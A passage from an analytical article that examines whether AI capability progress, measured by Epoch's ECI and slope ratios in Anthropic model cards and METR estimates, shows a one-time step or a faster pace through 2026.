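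That card has no updated slope ratio. Anthropic wrote only that Opus 5 left the ratios unchanged, because it calculates them from frontier models and treated Opus 5 as non-frontier. Yet Opus 5 had the highest score Anthropic had measured, 162.1 against 161.3 for Claude Mythos 5, a difference well within the error. Under the usual rule, Opus 5 would have counted as a record and lowered the slope after the break. Anthropic ran these tests on an earlier snapshot of Opus 5, so the score belongs to a date before the release.

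A fixed ratio hides the most useful evidence, which is how the ratio changes as later models are released. It would fall over time after a one-time step but stay the same after a regime change. Suppose Mythos Preview's 5.8 points above the old line were a permanent step, and later models stayed exactly that far above it. A line from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview is 3.6 times as steep as the old trend. A line from Opus 4.6 to a model released on 24 July would be only 1.9 times as steep, and a line to a model released a year after Opus 4.6 would be 1.4 times as steep.

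The next card, for Claude Mythos 5.1, lists scores on the same scale of 159.46 for Mythos 5, 160.73 for Opus 5 and 161.98 for Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5 came out in early June and Mythos 5.1 about 12 weeks later, at the start of September, so the 2.5-point gain between them is a pace of roughly 11 points a year. The old trend would have given a gain of 3.1 points in that time, and double that pace would have given 6.3. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview's jump was a one-time gain that moved the whole trend line upward without making later progress faster.

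This evidence is fairly good, but the margins are small. Anthropic re-estimates all its scores for each card, and between these two cards Mythos 5's score fell by 1.8 points and Opus 5's by 1.4. At the old pace, 1.8 points is about 1.6 months of progress, so re-estimation can shift a model's score as much as a fairly large dating error. Comparisons within one card are safer than comparisons between cards.

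Two other findings don't depend on release dates. Anthropic's measures of how much AI speeds up the company's research showed no sudden change when staff began using Opus 5. In METR's tests before release, Mythos 5.1 did well enough on one task, training a small language model as fast as possible on a limited budget, to suggest an above-trend gain in some abilities useful for AI research. METR also found it below expert level on work that calls for judgment. Progress may therefore have sped up in some abilities but not in the combined index.

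METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up since October 2025 seems to contradict Anthropic's conclusion. Part of the difference comes from the step at Mythos Preview, which appeared in the middle of METR's 12-month window. Adding a step of 5.8 points to the old pace gives a ratio of 1.4 from one end of the window to the other, or about 1.6 with a least-squares fit. Both ratios are near the bottom of METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The step alone could explain the lower values in the interval but not easily 1.9, so either something else sped up after the summer or the step was larger than 5.8 points.

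Denar.mk reports METR's result as a finding that internal models roughly double Anthropic's progress, with many uncertainties. A slope ratio can't support this causal claim, because a step produced by human research would raise the ratio in the same way.

### The public frontier after April 2026

Epoch AI's data up to the start of September 2026 still fit its line of 14 points a year. The last record in those data was Claude Fable 5, on 9 June, and the line is an extrapolation for later dates. The table compares the line with models released before and after that record.

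| Model | Release date | ECI | Epoch's line that day | Time lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | 155.9 | 159.9 | 3.3 months behind |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | 157.7 | 161.5 | 3.2 months behind |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 162.5 | 162.0 | 0.4 months ahead |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July 2026 | 161.1 | 163.1 | 1.7 months behind |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | 161.6 | 163.7 | 1.8 months behind |
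| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 169 | 165.3 | 3.1 months ahead |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | 174 | 167.9 | 5.2 months ahead |

The rows for Claude models are consistent with a jump at Anthropic. The four Opus models from 4.5 to 4.8 were on average three months behind the industry's line, and Fable 5 was slightly ahead of it. There was no lasting jump across the industry in June. No model beat Fable 5 for 86 days, and by the start of September the record was 2.4 months behind the line.

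The last two rows look different. Epoch gives their scores only as whole numbers and calculated them with its new scoring method, which moved the scores of strong models by about one point on average, or just under a month of progress. Astra's score is within Epoch's 90% range for its date, 162.0 to 170.8. Fable 5.2's score is at the upper edge of its range, which ends at 173.9. Epoch notes that Fable 5.2 scored above the trend's prediction but calls the score "just one data point".

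Shorter release lags are an unlikely explanation for the models' leads over the trend. To account for Fable 5.2's lead, the lags of earlier frontier models would have to be more than five months longer than its own, but most known lags since 2025 are only weeks long. OpenAI delayed Astra's release, and Anthropic had given partners access to Fable 5.2 before its release, so dating both models by end of training would probably increase their leads.

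Whether the pace has changed is much harder to tell. With the combined error of 2.8 months from the worked example, the two leads fit a lasting step of four months 8.6 times as well as they fit the old line. A doubling of the pace on 9 June fits them 1.1 times as well as the step does, which is practically no evidence for choosing between the two. Both alternatives also have an unfair advantage over the old line, because their numbers were chosen after the scores were known.

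Anthropic's releases add a reason to doubt that its September conclusion still holds. Astra is almost certainly better than Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released at the start of September, and Fable 5.2 scored about five points more than Astra. Anthropic's public models therefore probably gained more than five points in ten weeks, while Epoch's line would rise 2.7 points in that time. The gain could be a second step or the start of a faster pace.

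Later models will separate these possibilities, but not quickly. TecAdmin lists GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November and Google's Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, only days after Fable 5.2. A step and a doubled pace predict almost the same score that soon, and their predictions diverge over the following months.

| Date | Old line | Lasting step at Fable 5.2's height | Pace doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 November 2026 | 168 | 174 | 175 |
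| 1 January 2027 | 170 | 176 | 178 |
| 9 May 2027 | 175 | 181 | 188 |

Epoch's interval for a single strong model is about six points wide, so the two right-hand columns can't be clearly distinguished until the spring of 2027. If Fable 5.2 was a one-off and other models stay on the old line, none of them will beat its score until about the middle of April. A test limited to record-setting models would then have the same blind spot as after Mythos Preview, so the comparison needs to include the main models from every leading developer.
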